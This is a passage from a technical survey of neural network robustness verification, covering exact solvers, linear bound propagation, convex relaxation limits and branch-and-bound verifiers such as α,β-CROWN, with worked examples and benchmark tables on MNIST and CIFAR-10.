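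| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Unstable ReLUs | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 95.04% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| + ℓ₁ penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 505 | 82.17% | 22.0 |
| + tiny weights removed | 98.99% | 95.38% | 503 | 89.13% | 11.7 |
| + one-sided ReLUs replaced | 98.94% | 95.12% | 278 | 91.58% | 6.4 |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 95.13% | 101 | 94.33% | 0.5 |

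The first row covers only 100 images, with an hour each, because the solver was slow. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with two minutes each.

The five networks look equally robust under attack. They differ in how much the solver could prove about them in the time available, so the 19 per cent in the first row is not evidence that the first network is fragile. The solver left only five images undecided for the last network.

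Removing tiny weights halved the solving time with almost no effect on the number of unstable neurons, which confirms that this number only partly explains solving time. Xiao and colleagues also found that some problems with few unstable neurons took a long time to solve, and they did not know why.

Their larger network separates the effect of size from that of instability. It has the same architecture as the 48,064-ReLU network above, but only about 120 of its ReLUs were unstable after training with the stability penalty. Solving took 0.27 seconds, less than for the small network. Size still affected the total time, because computing the bounds beforehand took 157 seconds, compared with five for the small network.

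Making a network easier to verify can also make it less robust. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the stability penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09 to 20.27 per cent, but it lowered test accuracy from 50.69 to 40.45 per cent and accuracy under attack from 31.28 to 26.78 per cent. Counterexamples from the solver showed that the new network's true robust accuracy is at most 22.74 per cent. The old network's could be anywhere between 7.09 and 31.28 per cent, because the solver was too slow to narrow this range, so the old network may well have been the more robust of the two.

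### Exact methods today

Researchers still cannot reliably verify small MNIST networks that were not trained with verification in mind. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) tested a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each at a radius of 0.026, about a quarter of the one above. Attacks showed that at most 90 per cent of the images could be robust. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, the full mixed-integer encoding proved 40 per cent of the images robust, Marabou 28 per cent and nnenum 49 per cent. α,β-CROWN also proved 40 per cent, with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

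The same paper includes a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, more than 200 times as many. α,β-CROWN reached a verdict on every image, taking two seconds per image. This network was trained with the Wong–Kolter method and classified only 29 per cent of the images correctly, so there were also fewer images to verify.

In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran complete verifiers with default settings on a broad collection of MNIST networks from earlier papers. Of 2,500 instances with ReLU networks and a radius of 0.012, 2,308 were solved by at least one of three GPU-based verifiers but only 948 by all three, so the choice of verifier matters a lot even on this old dataset.

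Exact encodings are now often part of a larger method. Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images. For the remaining images, they give switches to only a few important ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation for the others, which makes each problem small enough to solve. Repeating this neuron by neuron tightens the bounds throughout the network. Their method left 8 to 15 per cent of images undecided on networks where α,β-CROWN alone had left 20 to 58 per cent. However, it is incomplete because some ReLUs never receive a switch. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues to check the boxes around several images together.

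Integer programming is also used to verify binarised networks. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) tests its methods on nine binarised MNIST classifiers. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses training for stability for a purpose other than robustness. It trains networks that replace a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem, where every unstable neuron adds a binary variable.

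### Measuring the error of approximate methods

An attack gives a lower bound on a network's error within a given radius, because it may miss adversarial examples. A relaxation gives an upper bound, because it may fail to certify robust images. For the small Wong–Kolter network at a radius of 0.1, these bounds were 4.11 and 5.82 per cent, which left 171 of the 10,000 images undecided. Exact verification found an error of 4.38 per cent, so the attack had missed adversarial examples for 27 of those images, and the relaxation had failed to certify the other 144, which were robust.

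Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results for the same architecture at larger radii, with a separate network for each:

| Radius | Error without perturbation | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Earlier certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

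Both approximations get worse as the radius grows. Among correctly classified images that had an adversarial example within the radius, PGD failed to find one for 11 per cent at a radius of 0.1 and 43 per cent at 0.4. Over the same range, the share of robust images that the relaxation could not certify rose from 1.5 to 26 per cent. PGD was most likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the box, presumably because few starting points lead there. Using more starting points would probably have found some of the missed examples.

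These networks are a favourable case for the relaxation, because their training made it tight. On ordinary MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. The best certified distance was less than half the exact one, so an image that is robust at 0.1 might be certified only up to 0.05.

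Exact distances can also test attacks and defences. In the searches that Reluplex finished, Carlini and colleagues found that the smallest possible adversarial change was on average about 12 per cent smaller than the one found by a strong attack, and sometimes 30 or 40 per cent smaller. In the 35 searches that finished both with and without adversarial training, the training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Since these are true minimum distances, a weak attack cannot explain the improvement. But the result covers only ten images and a network of 72 neurons, and the searches that finished may not be typical of the rest.

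Exact methods verify the network as a mathematical function, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that rounding can make the verdict wrong for the program that actually runs. Exact methods also give no verdict on images where they run out of time. On the 500-neuron network that Liao and colleagues tested, the full mixed-integer encoding left about half the images undecided, so it could not show whether the attacks on those images were too weak or the bounds too loose.

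## MNIST networks and the tightness of fast bounds

When an exact solver runs out of time, a verifier has to rely on bounds it can compute quickly. For image networks, these usually come from linear bound propagation, which needs no solver. Two groups published versions of this method within a few months of each other, CROWN (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr et al., 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) describes the two as mathematically identical.

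### One line above and one below

Take an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, and call its output a. Linear bound propagation keeps one line above the ReLU and one below it:

αz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line replaces the triangle's two lower sides. Keeping both lower sides would be tighter, but an expression containing p neurons with positive weights would then have 2ᵖ different lower bounds, one for each way of choosing between the two lower lines for every neuron.

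To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The inputs of these neurons are weighted sums of the layer before, so the result is a linear expression in that layer's outputs.
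3. Repeat step 2 for each earlier layer, until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression larger. For a box of radius ε around x₀, an expression A·x + c has the maximum A·x₀ + c + ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

The lines in step 2 depend on l and u, so the verifier first runs the same procedure on every hidden neuron, one layer at a time. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication. Zhang and colleagues could certify a radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

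To prove robustness, the verifier works backwards from the difference between two class scores. In an example by Singh and colleagues, the ranges computed separately for two outputs overlap (1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2), but the lower bound on their difference is 1, so the first is always larger.

### Choosing the lower slope

CROWN and DeepPoly both choose α to minimize the area between the two lines, so α is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if u is smaller. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues compared the radii that Fast-Lin and CROWN could certify against one randomly chosen wrong class. CROWN increased the average radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100 and the time per image from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds.

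The smallest area is the best choice for a neuron considered alone, but *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) points out that such locally optimal lines may not give the tightest final bound. The two-neuron network from the first section shows this clearly:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

The first neuron has a positive weight, so its upper line (x + 1)/2 replaces it. The second has a negative weight, so its lower line α(x − 0.5) replaces it, which gives

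y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

The input of the second neuron lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the area rule sets α to 0. Other values give very different bounds:

| α | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 (smallest area) | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 |

The true maximum is 0.5. The area rule gives a bound no better than plain intervals do, and α = 1 gives a much worse one. The best α is 0.25, where the terms in x cancel. Newer verifiers therefore adjust the slopes to tighten the final bound, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats an adjustable α as the standard form of the relaxation.

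The best bound here, 0.75, is the same as the triangle relaxation gave in the first section. No slope could give a better one, because the region between the two lines contains the whole triangle for every α. Adjusting slopes can make up for dropping one of the triangle's sides, but it cannot remove the error of the triangle relaxation itself.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, generalized this observation into a limit on a family of methods. Their framework covers every method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex region containing its graph, including CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and the bound that Wong and Kolter used in training. Wong and Kolter had worked with the dual problem, but Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the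 best dual bound equals the best bound from the relaxation itself. The dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives no tighter bound either.

For ReLU networks, the best method in the family uses the triangle relaxation throughout and solves linear programs exactly to bound every hidden neuron and the final margins. It is far too slow for ordinary use, but Salman and colleagues ran it to find out how much the best possible method of this kind could achieve. They solved about 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

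The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The true error under attack lies between the first two percentages, which come from Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver, given an hour per image. The "fast bound" is Wong and Kolter's.

| Training | Radius | Error at least | Error at most | Best single-neuron bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
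| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.3 | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

How close the best single-neuron bound comes to the exact answer depends heavily on the network. In the first four rows, perfect linear programming closes less than half of the gap between the fast bound and the true error. On the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.1, it closes at most about a quarter. In the last row, the best single-neuron bound almost reaches the exact answer. That network was trained to make the relaxation tight, and it misclassifies 39 per cent of the unperturbed images.

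For larger networks, Salman and colleagues compared the radius that each method could certify with the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. They had time for only ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the best single-neuron radius was typically 18 to 31 per cent below the PGD distance for Wong–Kolter networks, and 33 to 79 per cent below it for the others. On CIFAR-10 it was 25 to 52 per cent below. Some of this gap may exist because PGD missed closer adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues computed exact distances on their tiny MNIST network, and a strong attack came fairly close to them on average, so this part of the gap is probably small if that network is any guide.

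Salman and colleagues list three ways the relaxation loses accuracy. Every unstable neuron adds some error. Loose ranges in early layers make the triangles in later layers larger. Each neuron's triangle also depends only on that neuron's own range, even though two neurons in a layer may be unable to reach their extremes together.

### Joint constraints on several neurons

Another two-neuron example, which Singh and colleagues use to explain DeepPoly, isolates this last problem:

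s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2, so plain intervals allow s to reach 4. The upper line for an input z is z/2 + 1, and adding the two lines gives

s ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. The choice of α is irrelevant because no lower line appears in the calculation.

The error arises because the two inputs, z₁ and z₂, cannot both be large. If z₁ is 2, then x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and z₂ is 0. In general |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, so the outputs satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2. Combining the separate triangles does not yield this inequality, but a verifier that analyzes both neurons together can derive it and obtain the exact maximum.

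Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) built a method called k-ReLU on this idea in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. It jointly relaxes groups of k neurons in a layer, and other verifiers can use the resulting constraints. But a layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, and the exact joint relaxation becomes more complicated as the group grows. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) therefore compute approximate joint relaxations in *PRIMA*. On ReLU image classifiers, their verifier proved robustness for up to 14 per cent more images than earlier methods.

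The relaxation by Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, which uses all the values that feed into a neuron, gets past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. Consider the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which yields an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. Grouping neurons, as k-ReLU does, does not help because only one neuron is unstable. But x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, and this inequality lowers the bound to exactly 1. On a standard collection of image networks, a fast propagation method that Tjandraatmadja and Anderson built on such inequalities verified more images than the best possible method within the convex relaxation barrier.

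### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of a ReLU with input z and output a:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a(a − z) = 0.

The last condition forces a to equal either 0 or z, but its products of variables make the problem non-convex. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these in a matrix. If each entry equalled the product it replaces, the matrix would be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues) and have rank one. The relaxation still requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite but drops the rank requirement, which makes the problem convex.

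The matrix also contains products of different neurons, so the relaxation accounts for how they vary together. For the sum s above, it gives a bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, compared with 3 from the triangles. However, Salman and colleagues note that the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

The matrix makes this hard to scale, since 10,000 neurons have 100 million pairwise products. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) presents an algorithm that avoids storing the matrix. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and each step takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network. On two networks not trained to be easy to verify, certified accuracy rose from 1 to 88 per cent for MNIST and from 6 to 40 per cent for CIFAR-10. These gains are much larger than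 those Salman and colleagues got from perfect linear programming, though the networks were different.

*(DNN)^2* (2026) builds on a proof that verifying a ReLU network is equivalent to a completely positive program, a convex problem over a restricted set of matrices. This formulation is exact but hard to solve, because even checking whether a matrix belongs to that set is NP-hard. The paper therefore uses a larger set, the matrices that are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries.

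### What the relaxations can express

Many networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact on one of them and loose on another. The barrier may therefore come from how people build and train networks, in which case a better network for the same function would avoid it.

Baader and colleagues studied this for continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its lower and upper bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. For each kind of function of one variable, the table shows whether every such function can be computed by some network for which the relaxation is precise.

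| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed slope of 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Open" means open as of 2023. With two or more variables, the answer for single-neuron relaxations becomes no in every column, even for functions that are both monotone and convex. In particular, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has a precise triangle relaxation. A different network might give the right bound on the box above, instead of 1.5, but no network gives the right bound on every box. Baader and colleagues call this surprising because finding the range of a monotone function is trivial and only requires evaluating it at two corners of the box.

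The theorem rules out exact bounds but allows very good ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, for any continuous function on a bounded, closed set and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function in such a way that even plain intervals give the function's range to within that tolerance. The theory does not establish whether training can find such networks or how large they would have to be.

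Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether joint constraints remove the barrier altogether. They considered the tightest possible relaxation that works one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of everything a layer can do, however many neurons it has. Their first theorem concerns any convex polytope X of permitted inputs with more than one point, and any number T > 0. There is always a ReLU network f for which

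(lower bound from the relaxation) ≤ (true minimum of f on X) − T.

The same holds for upper bounds, so the error can be as large as one likes.

The example has two inputs between −1 and 1. After the first layer, the reachable points (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over these points is 1. But the point (1, 1) is halfway between the tips of the spikes, so any convex set that contains both tips also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough number makes the error as large as required.

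The second theorem covers relaxations that treat several layers at once. In a network with L layers, the relaxation may take the exact convex hull of every run of αL consecutive layers (rounded down, but at least one), for any fixed fraction α below 1. Its error can still exceed any T. The proof inserts layers that do nothing between the two halves of a network like the one above, until no such run reaches from one half to the other. Mao and colleagues call this a universal convex barrier, which slightly overstates the result. The convex hull of all L layers gives exact bounds, as does the completely positive program, which describes the whole network at once.

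A third theorem is more encouraging. For every ReLU network f and every such X, there is another network g that agrees with f on X and for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Single-neuron relaxations have no such guarantee, and the maximum function is a counterexample. However, the proof builds g by clipping the outputs of f to their true minimum and maximum, so building g this way requires already knowing the bounds that verification is meant to compute.

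### When a looser bound wins

A verifier can split the problem into cases, and in the time it takes to compute one tight bound, it could compute many loose ones. The tightest bound it has time to compute may therefore not be the best choice.

Suppose the task is to prove s ≤ 2.5 in the example with two ReLUs. The joint constraint proves it in one computation. Linear bounds need five:

- For the whole problem, the bound is 3, so the verifier splits on z₁.
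- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the bound is 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on z₂.
- In each of the last two cases, both neurons are stable and the bound is 2.

The joint constraint is therefore the better choice only if computing it takes less than five times as long as a linear bound.

The difference in running time can be far greater for real networks. Salman and colleagues estimate that their best single-neuron method needs roughly 10,000 linear programs per image for a network with 10,000 neurons. At ten seconds each, that is about 28 hours. Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN, took about a minute for a network of similar size, so it could run about 1,700 times in 28 hours, enough to bound all 1,024 cases that arise from fixing the states of ten neurons. This comparison is rough because the networks and machines were different.

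Salman and colleagues also ran the exact solver, which adds splitting to the triangle relaxation. For the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.03, an hour of solving per image reduced the upper bound on the error to 5.78 per cent, compared with 10.04 per cent for the best single-neuron bound without splitting. Splitting similarly made up for ReluVal's loose bounds on the ACAS Xu networks.

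Splitting becomes ineffective when too many neurons are unstable. On the ordinary network at a radius of 0.05, the exact solver lowered the upper bound only from 97.95 to 94.04 per cent, while attacks succeeded on 53.37 per cent of the images. If deciding an image takes 40 splits in every branch, there are about a trillion cases, too many to check even if each bound is computed a thousand times faster. A tighter relaxation that avoids most of those splits can be worth using even if it is far slower to compute, which is probably why semidefinite methods did so well on networks not trained for verification.

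Mao and colleagues proved that branch and bound never needs more cases with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. But their comparison assumes the search continues until every bound is exact, and that a single-neuron method closes a case only when every neuron in that case is stable. A verifier proving s ≤ 2.5 can stop as soon as its upper bound is 2.5 or lower. With linear bounds, it closed the case z₁ ≤ 0 while the second neuron was still unstable.

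Verifiers increasingly combine the two approaches. *Clip-and-Verify* describes methods that add tighter constraints to linear bound propagation, so the verifier can use them in every case without calling a solver. Its own method shrinks the input box using constraints the search has already produced, and calculates the new box with a simple formula. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes substitution back through the layers as a common, lightweight way to tighten bounds.

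## CIFAR-10 networks and branch and bound

CIFAR-10 networks posed verification problems too large for exact solvers and too hard for a single pass of fast bounds. The CIFAR-10 dataset contains 60,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of object or animal. Every pixel has three colour values, so a network receives 3,072 inputs, almost four times as many as for an MNIST digit.

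Small fully connected networks classify photographs badly, so most CIFAR-10 benchmarks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Such a layer has few weights but many neurons. In one standard benchmark network, the first layer has 392 parameters and 2,048 ReLUs.

Later benchmarks also have residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x). A verifier has to track the two terms together. If x lies between −1 and 1 and g(x) = −x, the sum is always 0, but adding their separate ranges gives −2 to 2. Linear bound propagation avoids this error by working backwards along both paths to write each term as an expression in x, then adding the expressions, so x and −x cancel.

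### The benchmark networks

The first standard set came from OVAL, a research group at the University of Oxford, and the 2020 verifier competition used it. It has three networks:

| Network | Hidden layers | ReLUs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 3,172 | 106,000 |
| Wide | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 6,244 | 215,000 |
| Deep | 4 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 6,756 | 55,000 |

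Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN* that each network has 100 properties. Each property specifies an image, a radius for that image and one wrong class. The verifier only has to rule out that class, not all nine wrong classes.

The 2021 competition added two residual networks for CIFAR-10, one with two residual blocks and a radius of 2/255, the other with four blocks and a radius of 1/255. In 2022 the organisers moved on to larger residual networks for CIFAR-100 and for TinyImageNet, a dataset of slightly larger photographs in 200 classes. Three of these larger networks were still in use in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, each has eight residual blocks and 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and the largest is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The radius is 1/255 and the time limit is 100 seconds.

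The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these larger networks, removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust with a single pass of bound propagation. In 2026 SuperSimple, which tightens its bounds but never splits, proved none of the 400 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. Verifiers that can split quickly do better on benchmarks like these.

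### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN is named after two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten CROWN's bounds. The first set, α, contains the slopes of the lower lines that replace unstable ReLUs. After computing the final bound, α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to improve all the slopes together, much as training improves a network's weights. It can stop at any point because the slopes give a valid bound at every step.

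The ranges of the hidden neurons also depend on slopes. Giving each neuron its own set of slopes would require about L²d² variables for L layers of d neurons. Wang and colleagues let neurons in the same layer share one set, which reduces the number to about L²d.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows why the verifier also needs the second set, β:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

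Suppose the property is that y never falls below −0.1. It holds, because the true minimum is 0. For a lower bound, the first neuron's lower line αx and the second neuron's upper line (x + 1)/4 replace the ReLUs, which gives

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2.

The best slope is 0.5, and the bound is −0.5. The verifier has to split.

In the case x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so y ≥ x/2 − 1/2 ≥ −0.5. But ordinary bound propagation minimises x/2 − 1/2 over the original box, which includes negative values of x. The minimum is −1, at x = −1, which is worse than the bound before the split.

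A linear program could enforce x ≥ 0, but linear programs are hard to run in parallel on a GPU. Wang and colleagues instead subtract βx from the bound, where β is any number that is at least 0. Wherever x ≥ 0, this can only lower the expression, so it remains a valid lower bound:

y ≥ (1/2 − β)x − 1/2.

With β = 1/2 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is −0.5 again. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for moving a constraint into the quantity being minimised.

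In a deep network, the verifier does this at every layer as it works backwards. If it has split a neuron with input z, it subtracts βz in the case z ≥ 0 and adds βz in the case z < 0, with a separate β for each split. For a box of radius ε around an image x₀, the result is

f(x) ≥ (a + Pβ)·x₀ + q·β + c − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁.

Here f is the margin that must stay positive, and a·x + c is the lower bound that CROWN gives without multipliers. The matrix P and the vector q express the split constraints in terms of the network's inputs, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. In the small example, a = 1/2, c = −1/2, P = −1, q = 0, x₀ = 0 and ε = 1.

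Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can stop after a few steps. Wang and colleagues proved that if the hidden neurons' ranges stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with triangle relaxations and split constraints. Adjusting the ranges as well can give a tighter bound.

The example is still undecided, because both halves have a bound of −0.5. Splitting the second neuron produces four cases:

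- If x ≥ 0.5, then y = 1 − x, which is at least 0.
- If x is between 0 and 0.5, then y = x, and a multiplier of 1 gives the bound 0.
- If x ≤ 0 and the second neuron is inactive, then y = 0.
- The remaining case requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, which is impossible.

The multipliers also reveal the impossible case, because increasing them in that case raises the bound without limit. CROWN without multipliers cannot detect such contradictions, so a complete verifier built on it still needs a linear programming solver. The proof requires seven bounds in total: one for the whole problem, two for the halves and four for the last cases.

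### Choosing splits and running them in parallel

There are thousands of unstable neurons to choose from, and a bad split can waste half the remaining time. The BaBSR rule estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for them and picks the one with the best bound.

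The verifier then bounds many cases at once. They share the same network and differ only in their splits, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can process them as one batch of matrix multiplications.

The table shows average results on the OVAL networks, with a time limit of one hour per property. The share of properties that timed out is in brackets. "Cases" is the average number of branches on the base network.

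| Verifier | Cases | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 1,021 | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Fast-and-Complete | 119,523 | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| A.set with BaBSR | 12,005 | 382 s (7%) | 166 s (3%) | 190 s (2%) |
| BaDNB | 38,239 | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 11 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6 s (0%) |
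| β-CROWN with FSB | 208,018 | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 6 s (0%) |

The first and fifth rows use the same rule for choosing splits. On the base network, β-CROWN bounded about 2,250 cases per second, while the linear programs bounded fewer than one every two seconds. β-CROWN was therefore about 5,000 times as fast, though some of the difference comes from hardware, since the figures for the other verifiers come from their own developers.

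Fast-and-Complete computes CROWN-style bounds on a GPU but ignores split constraints. It timed out on 17 of the 100 base properties, compared with six for β-CROWN with BaBSR, which suggests that β-CROWN's multipliers for those constraints matter as well as speed. A.set uses a relaxation tighter than the triangle relaxation. It needed about one fortieth as many cases as β-CROWN with the same splitting rule and had almost as few timeouts on the base network, so its tighter bounds nearly made up for its lower speed.

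A few timeouts dominate these averages. For β-CROWN with FSB, three base properties ran for the full hour, which accounts for 108 of the 118 seconds in the average. The other 97 took about ten seconds each on average. A method may therefore halve the average time by solving three more properties, even if it is no faster on the rest.

The deep network has the most ReLUs and the fewest parameters, and β-CROWN solved all its properties. This doesn't prove that deep networks are easier to verify, because each network's properties use their own images and perturbation radii.

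Fast splitting also outperformed the semidefinite relaxations, which had done well on networks not trained for verification. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on one MNIST network and six CIFAR-10 networks, using 200 images for each and a radius of 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and β-CROWN had the higher certified accuracy on all seven. On one CIFAR-10 network, it certified 46.5 per cent of the images, taking 32 seconds per image on average. The semidefinite method certified 32.8 per cent and took more than 25 hours per image. Attacks showed that up to 65 per cent of the images could be robust, so β-CROWN left 37 of the 200 undecided.

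### Cutting planes

Splitting does not change the triangle relaxation of the neurons that are still unstable. A cutting plane tightens this relaxation by adding an inequality that holds for every real computation of the network but excludes some points that the relaxation allows. The joint constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 from the previous section is an example.

GCP-CROWN (2022) added general cutting planes to bound propagation. It gives each inequality its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split, so the calculation still suits a GPU. It was the first verifier to solve the whole 2020 OVAL set, including the kind of properties on which β-CROWN had timed out. On a harder OVAL set from 2021, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in that year's competition.

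The original version got its inequalities from an integer programming solver, which scales poorly to large networks. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement called BICCOS, which derives the inequalities from cases that the search has already proved.

Suppose the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. Let sᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 otherwise. Any counterexample must differ from this case in at least one of the three states, so it satisfies

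s₁ + s₂ + (1 − s₃) ≤ 2.

If the proof still works without the constraint on neuron 1, the inequality becomes s₂ + (1 − s₃) ≤ 1. This stronger inequality also applies where neuron 1 is inactive, so the verifier may not have to repeat the same work there. Reluplex used a related idea when it traced a contradiction back to the splits that caused it.

α,β-CROWN won the 2024 competition with BICCOS included, but the team also changed its splitting rules and its use of the GPU that year, so the win does not measure how much the new cuts contributed.

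### Clipping

Most implementations keep the hidden neurons' ranges from before the first split. *Clip-and-Verify* explains that hidden neurons outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, so recomputing all their ranges for every case takes more time than the tighter triangles save.

The two-neuron network shows what this wastes. In the case x ≥ 0, the second neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the verifier still uses the old lower limit of −1.5. With the correct range, the neuron's upper line becomes x/2, and

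y ≥ x − 2 · x/2 = 0.

That settles the case without a second split. When x ≤ 0, the second neuron is always inactive, so y is 0. The whole proof now needs three bounds instead of seven.

Clip-and-Verify obtains such ranges with little computation by reusing the linear formulas in the inputs that bound propagation has already produced for each hidden neuron. These formulas turn a split into a linear constraint on the inputs. A counterexample must also break the property, which gives another constraint. *Relaxed clipping* finds the smallest box that contains all the permitted inputs satisfying a constraint, then evaluates the stored formulas on that box. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, then x₁ is at most 0.5 because x₂ is at least 0, and likewise x₂ is at most 0.5.

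On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, rerunning bound propagation can take ten seconds per case, while evaluating the stored formulas takes 0.3 seconds.

The smaller box still contains points that break the constraint, so in the example it allows x₁ + x₂ to reach 1. *Complete clipping* keeps the constraint itself and finds the correct maximum of 0.5. With one constraint, it optimises a single multiplier exactly by sorting the points where the formula changes slope. With several constraints, it improves one multiplier at a time. In one test, a round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten steps, and the average errors were similar.

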